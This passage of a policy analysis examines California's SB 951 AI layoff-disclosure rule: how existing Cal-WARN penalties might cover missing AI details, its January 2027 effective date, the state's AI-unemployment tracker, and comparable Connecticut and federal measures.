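| Section | What it does | Whether it covers missing AI details |
|---|---|---|
| 1401 | Requires 60 days' notice in subdivision (a) and the AI details in subdivision (d) | Creates the duty but sets no penalty |
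| 1402 | Makes an employer liable for back pay and benefits if it fails to give workers the notice that subdivision (a) requires | Uncertain |
| 1403 | Sets a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to give EDD and local officials the notice that subdivision (a) requires | Uncertain |
| 1406 | Lets the Labor Commissioner inspect records, investigate and issue citations | Probably, but a citation may have no penalty attached |

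The employer's best argument is that sections 1402 and 1403 refer to subdivision (a), which covers who must get notice and when, and not to subdivision (d). A company that gave everyone 60 days' notice has done what subdivision (a) requires. If legislators had wanted employers to pay for leaving out the AI details, they could have added a reference to subdivision (d) to both sections, but LegiScan shows that the final bill amended only sections 1400.5 and 1401 and added section 1402.7.

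The bill's history gives this argument only a little support. The July version would also have amended sections 1403 and 1406, according to LegiScan, and the Legislature dropped those changes in August. But the new penalty in that version was for failing to send the hiring disruption notice, so dropping the penalty along with the notice doesn't show that legislators wanted the layoff disclosures to go unenforced.

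Workers could argue that a notice counts only if it has the required contents, because otherwise an employer could send a blank page 60 days ahead and owe nothing. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes employers as liable if they fail to give "the required Cal-WARN notice", which could mean a notice with everything the law requires. The federal regulations excuse small, inadvertent errors, which implies that large or deliberate ones can make a notice invalid.

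This argument is strong when the notice omits the layoff date, because workers can't prepare without it. It is weaker when the AI details are missing, because someone who knows that the job will end on June 1 can do most of the preparation a layoff notice is meant to allow, even without knowing that a chatbot is the reason. A court could well decide that omitting those details violated section 1401 but that the timely notice still counted as notice.

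The same question applies to the items that SB 617 added in 2025, such as the description of CalFresh, because they are also in section 1401 but outside subdivision (a). A court ruling on a notice that omitted one of those items would help predict how a court would treat a notice that omitted the AI details.

If the 60 agents in Sacramento each earned $200 a day and a court treated the incomplete notice as no notice, the company could owe them $516,000 in back pay alone. If the court accepted the company's reading, the company would owe nothing.

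A court that sided with the workers might still award much less than the maximum. Cal-WARN deducts wages the employer paid during the violation. If the violation covered the 60 days before the layoff, when the agents were still working and being paid, little or no back pay might be left to award. A judge can also reduce the penalty for an employer that acted reasonably and in good faith. Because "substantial" is undefined, an employer that kept a record of how it reached its decision could often show that it acted this way.

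Littler is right that SB 951 adds no new penalty, but the existing penalties may still cover a missing disclosure. The employer's reading, that they don't, seems more likely to succeed because the references to subdivision (a) are explicit and half a million dollars is a harsh penalty for omitting a few lines. But that reading isn't certain enough for a careful employer to rely on, especially when the lines are so easy to include.

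The Labor Commissioner may be better placed than the workers to enforce the rule. The company's records might include a budget request for a chatbot to replace 25 agents, which would be much better evidence than a laid-off agent is likely to have. The commissioner might also be able to use the power to order temporary relief to make the company send a corrected notice, which would be a more fitting remedy than back pay. But the commissioner needs a reason to investigate, and if the notice doesn't mention AI, that reason would probably have to come from a worker, a union or the company's own public statements.

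### When the duty begins

The AI disclosures become mandatory on January 1, 2027. The signed text does not contain the July 2027 effective date that Giella gave in December.

SB 951 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the California Constitution, an ordinary law passed in a regular session takes effect on the first January 1 that comes at least 90 days after it is enacted, and Newsom signed SB 951 93 days before the new year. The law has no urgency clause, which would have let it start sooner, and it doesn't set a later date for its own rules to begin.

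The July date probably comes from SB 947, the law on automated firing that Newsom signed the same day. That law takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). An article covering both laws could easily have given SB 947's date for SB 951.

Other official documents are consistent with the January date. The Senate Committee on Appropriations gave January 1, 2027 as the effective date when it analyzed an earlier version of the bill in May. Newsom signed SB 617, the previous change to section 1401, in 2025, and it likewise took effect the following January 1, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026).

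Because the new duty concerns what a notice must contain, the date of the notice probably matters more than the date of the layoff. A company that sends its notices on December 30, 2026 for layoffs in early March can probably leave out the AI details, while one that sends them on January 2 cannot. If employers give exactly 60 days' notice, the first layoffs covered by the new disclosures will take place on March 2, 2027.

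## Preparations in California and rules elsewhere, to December 2026

On May 21, 2026, the day after the Senate passed SB 951, Newsom signed an executive order on AI and jobs that directed state agencies to recommend changes to Cal-WARN and start measuring AI's effects on employment. A public dashboard was running five weeks later. The recommendations were due on November 17, but no public version seems to have appeared by early December. Outside California, a Connecticut law that took effect in October connects layoff notices with AI, and a bill in Congress would require companies to report AI layoffs to the federal government.

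### What the executive order asked for

The order, which the California Governor's Office published as *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), has 14 parts. Three of them deal with layoff notices or with the kind of data SB 951 was meant to collect:

- The Labor and Workforce Development Agency, which oversees EDD and the Department of Industrial Relations, had 180 days to recommend revisions to Cal-WARN. The revised law should respond to "emerging industry trends" and provide early warning data on them.
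- EDD had 90 days to launch a dashboard of AI's effects on employment in different sectors, based on unemployment insurance records.
- Twice a year through the end of 2027, EDD must summarize what businesses tell it about how new technology affects their hiring and workforce decisions.

The order imposed no new duties on employers. The law firm Fisher Phillips told employers in its note *California Governor Aims to Soften AI's Impact on Workers* that the order did not affect them yet.

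Newsom also asked the agency to review severance pay and other support for displaced workers, and to plan how to get more people into Work Share. That program, which the order describes as underused, pays partial unemployment benefits to workers whose employers cut hours instead of jobs. These parts of the order could eventually matter more to a worker replaced by software than the review of Cal-WARN, since SB 951 provides neither money nor an alternative to the layoff.

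### How the dashboard works

The state launched the California AI-Unemployment Tracker on June 25, almost two months before the deadline, as the California Governor's Office announced in *California becomes the first state to launch a tool to monitor* (2026). EDD built it with the California Policy Lab, a research center at the University of California.

People who apply for unemployment insurance choose their occupation from a standard list. The California Policy Lab gives each occupation two scores for exposure to AI, according to its *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). One score reflects whether language models could at least halve the time the occupation's tasks take. The other reflects how often people use Anthropic's Claude for those tasks. The tracker counts new claims each month from occupations in the top quarter of scores, such as customer service representatives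 and software developers, and compares them with claims from less exposed occupations, such as truck drivers and nursing assistants.

The lab's first report found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Their share of all claims was not significantly higher than before the pandemic. But claims rose after ChatGPT's release in 2022 among college graduates in exposed occupations and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they were still elevated in May 2026.

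AI probably did not start that rise. Few companies could have replaced staff with a chatbot that had just been released, and technology companies were already shrinking after the pandemic hiring boom. The end of that boom is a weaker explanation for why claims stayed high for more than three years, so AI may have contributed later.

### What the tracker can detect

The tracker measures the kind of work people did, not why they lost it. In the Sacramento example, all 60 support agents would count as highly exposed if they claimed benefits, including the 35 whose client had left. A warehouse worker replaced by a robot might count as low exposure, because both scores are about language models. The lab calls the tracker a descriptive signal and warns against treating it as evidence of why people lost their jobs. Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026) reported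 similar advice from experts to officials who might base decisions on the tracker.

Moving the figures would also take many layoffs. In October, claims from the most exposed occupations on the Claude-based measure averaged about 64,500 a month over three months, down 1,300 from the previous average. The lab considered this an ordinary fluctuation. Raising the average by 1,300 would take 3,900 extra claims in a single month, equivalent to 65 layoffs the size of the one in Sacramento if every worker filed a claim.

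The finding of no surge is therefore compatible with a fair number of AI layoffs. The rough estimate based on Challenger's count is 28,000 announced AI cuts in California, or about 2,500 a month. That is about 5% of claims from the most exposed occupations on the other measure. Some of those cuts have not happened yet, and not everyone who loses a job claims benefits, so the effect on claims would be smaller.

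Seasonal hiring can also hide a change or make it look like the opposite, which could mislead a legislator who sees only unadjusted figures. The lab reported that exposed claims rose modestly in September after seasonal adjustment, but its unadjusted averages fell by 4.4% on one measure and 9.1% on the other.

The Governor's Office also reported that no age group stood out. This is little evidence about workers aged 22 to 25, for whom the Stanford payroll study found the clearest losses, because the tracker's chart leaves out everyone under 26. That group has too few claims for a reliable trend, although the downloadable data include it.

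People file claims only after they have lost their jobs, though officials describe the tracker as an early warning system. The lab published October's data on November 12, so someone laid off on October 5 entered the public figures more than five weeks later. A Cal-WARN notice for the same layoff would have reached EDD in early August. But the tracker also includes small layoffs, which require no notice.

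Once SB 951 takes effect, EDD will have both employers' reports and unemployment claims. It could check whether claims from customer service workers rise where employers have reported replacing them, and whether they also rise where no employer has. The second comparison might be more useful, since New York's experience suggests that many employers will not mention AI. Even so, if a company replaces 30 agents and lays off nobody else, EDD will see only a few more claims, with no reason given.

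### EDD's other preparations

When employers do not replace departing workers, employment figures fall, but unemployment claims cannot show the lost jobs. The California Employment Development Department (EDD) is working to combine the state's employment data with measures of AI exposure, including new federal categories, its director, Nancy Farias, said in *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*. The combined data could show whether exposed occupations are shrinking without layoffs, but not why.

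Under the order, employers are asked about the reason only for the twice-yearly summary of business feedback. The summary covers hiring as well as layoffs, so it could replace a little of the information California lost when the Assembly removed the hiring disruption notice. No summary seems to have been published yet, and the order sets no date for the first.

The usefulness of the feedback will depend largely on how EDD collects it, and the order doesn't say how many businesses EDD must ask or how to choose them. A confidential survey of a representative sample could produce fairly candid answers, as the central bank surveys did, while comments from companies that volunteer would be close to useless for estimates. Either would be less precise than the dropped notice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version of SB 951 would have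 required an employer that permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI or automation to report how many positions occupied in the previous quarter it had decided not to refill.

The state also gave nearly $750,000 to the California Workforce Association to write an AI strategy for the 45 local workforce boards, according to the California Employment Development Department (EDD)'s *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026). The money, less than $17,000 per board, pays for planning, not retraining. The executive order separately directed EDD to write a "playbook" for the boards on helping people who lose jobs in exposed occupations. The boards receive Cal-WARN notices, so the playbook could set out a different response for notices that mention AI. For example, a board that learns that software has replaced 25 support agents could steer them toward other occupations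 at its first meeting with them.

Employers preparing for SB 951 need guidance on how to decide whether AI was a substantial cause of a layoff. When SB 617 changed the layoff notice, the California Employment Development Department issued a bulletin that listed the new contents, referred employers to its layoff notice webpage and gave an email address for questions. That was enough for a law that mainly required set paragraphs and contact details, but a similar list of SB 951's four items would not help employers make this decision.

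### Whether longer notice or the hiring notice could return

Duane Morris (2026), a law firm, calculated that the Cal-WARN recommendations were due on November 17 and told employers that notice rules might change, particularly for layoffs driven by AI. The order requires the agency to give the recommendations to the governor but doesn't require anyone to publish them. The agency may therefore have met the deadline even though there is no public version, and nobody outside the administration can tell whether it proposed 90 days' notice or a hiring notice.

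The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), described the aim of the order's review as making sure the law can provide early warning data. Ogletree Deakins thought the review might lead to changes in the thresholds that trigger a notice. Such changes would fit the aim well, because lowering the threshold from 50 workers, or adding up layoffs over 90 days as the federal act does, would give EDD information about layoffs it doesn't currently hear about.

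Ninety days' notice would also fit, since EDD would get the same information a month sooner. But the extra month would help workers more than it would improve the data, and the order's instruction on Cal-WARN does not mention giving workers more time. A hiring notice seems less likely to return through this review, because Cal-WARN is about people who lose jobs and the Legislature has already asked EDD to consider public notice of hiring freezes in the study due by January 2028.

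Employers had asked the Legislature to wait for the review, but it passed SB 951 eleven weeks before the recommendations were due. Legislators have just rejected a lower threshold, a longer notice period and a hiring notice, and they may not want to reconsider all three. Any of these changes would need a new law, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next governor would decide whether to sign it. Reuters (2026) took the review as a sign that policymakers increasingly doubt whether existing law deals adequately with AI. That was a reasonable interpretation in August, but some policymakers may now think SB 951 has fixed the problem.

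### Connecticut's law and the federal bill

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, deals mostly with AI systems that make or assist decisions about people. For example, companies must tell job applicants when they use such systems in hiring. The act also has a rule about layoffs, which Giella describes confusingly, writing that employers must issue layoff notices "to evaluate" whether workforce reductions are connected to AI or other technological changes. This most likely means that an employer that already has to give notice must also disclose whether there is such a connection.

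The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is a bill in Congress. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025. Representatives Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, introduced a House version in June 2026. The table compares the two measures, using the most likely meaning of Connecticut's rule.

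| | Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In effect since October 2026 | Introduced in both houses; not law |
| Who reports | Employers that owe a layoff notice | Companies and federal agencies |
| What triggers a report | A workforce reduction large enough to require notice | AI-related layoffs |
| Hiring | A layoff notice would not reveal jobs left unfilled | Jacobs says the data would include "hiring shifts" |
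| Who sees the data | At least the state agency that receives layoff notices | The U.S. Department of Labor, and the public through a compiled report |
| Cost of a false report | No back pay under the Federal WARN Act, which doesn't ask for the reason; any penalty would have to come from state law | Possible prosecution, since knowingly giving a federal agency false information is generally a crime |

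Connecticut has no general layoff notice law like Cal-WARN, so its rule presumably applies to notices under the federal WARN Act. That would make the rule narrower than California's in one respect. A layoff of 60 of the 200 full-time staff at one office would require notice in California, but it falls below the federal percentage threshold, so a Connecticut company would have no notice in which to mention AI.

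Connecticut's causation standard seems looser than California's, however, because a layoff can be "connected" to AI without AI being a substantial cause of it. A company that cut 500 jobs, 30 of them because of software, might leave AI out of a California notice but would find it harder to deny any connection in Connecticut. A company like Oracle, which cut jobs to pay for AI infrastructure, might also have to answer yes in Connecticut if a connection to spending on AI is enough.

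If Connecticut requires an answer in every notice, officials there will be able to tell a no from a missing answer, which EDD can't do under SB 951. New York's form also makes this possible, but no employer has answered yes in the published counts. Connecticut's law is two months old, which is too new to show whether employers answer differently when the question is in a statute.

The federal bill would collect data separately from layoff notices, so workers would get no extra warning and would not necessarily learn why they had lost their jobs. But a company could have to report layoffs too small to require a notice, unless the bill set a similar minimum. Without such a minimum, the firm of 400 that replaced 30 people in accounts could appear in the federal figures but not in California's. Including federal agencies would also provide data on public employment, which SB 951 dropped in July.

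Hawley argued for the bill by saying that experts project AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Some do, but others expect far less, and the unemployment rate was 4% in November. This disagreement is a good reason to collect the data. Jacobs made the case more cautiously, saying that nobody yet knows when or how much AI will change the workforce. Both versions of the bill lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't passed by then.

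### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Ogletree Deakins points out in its note on Newsom's order that the Trump administration has taken executive actions meant to let federal policy override state and local AI laws. The federal government would need an act of Congress, a valid regulation or a successful lawsuit to displace SB 951, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

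SB 951 would be an unusual target for federal limits on state AI laws, because it only adds to what employers must disclose about layoffs and does not restrict how companies build or use AI. Congress has long left layoff disclosure partly to the states, and the federal WARN Act preserves any additional rights that state law gives workers. A federal law that barred states from regulating AI in general might still cover the new disclosures, depending on its wording. Even then, the part of SB 951 that deals with "other automated technology" could survive, in which case California employers would have to report jobs lost to conventional robots but not those lost to AI.
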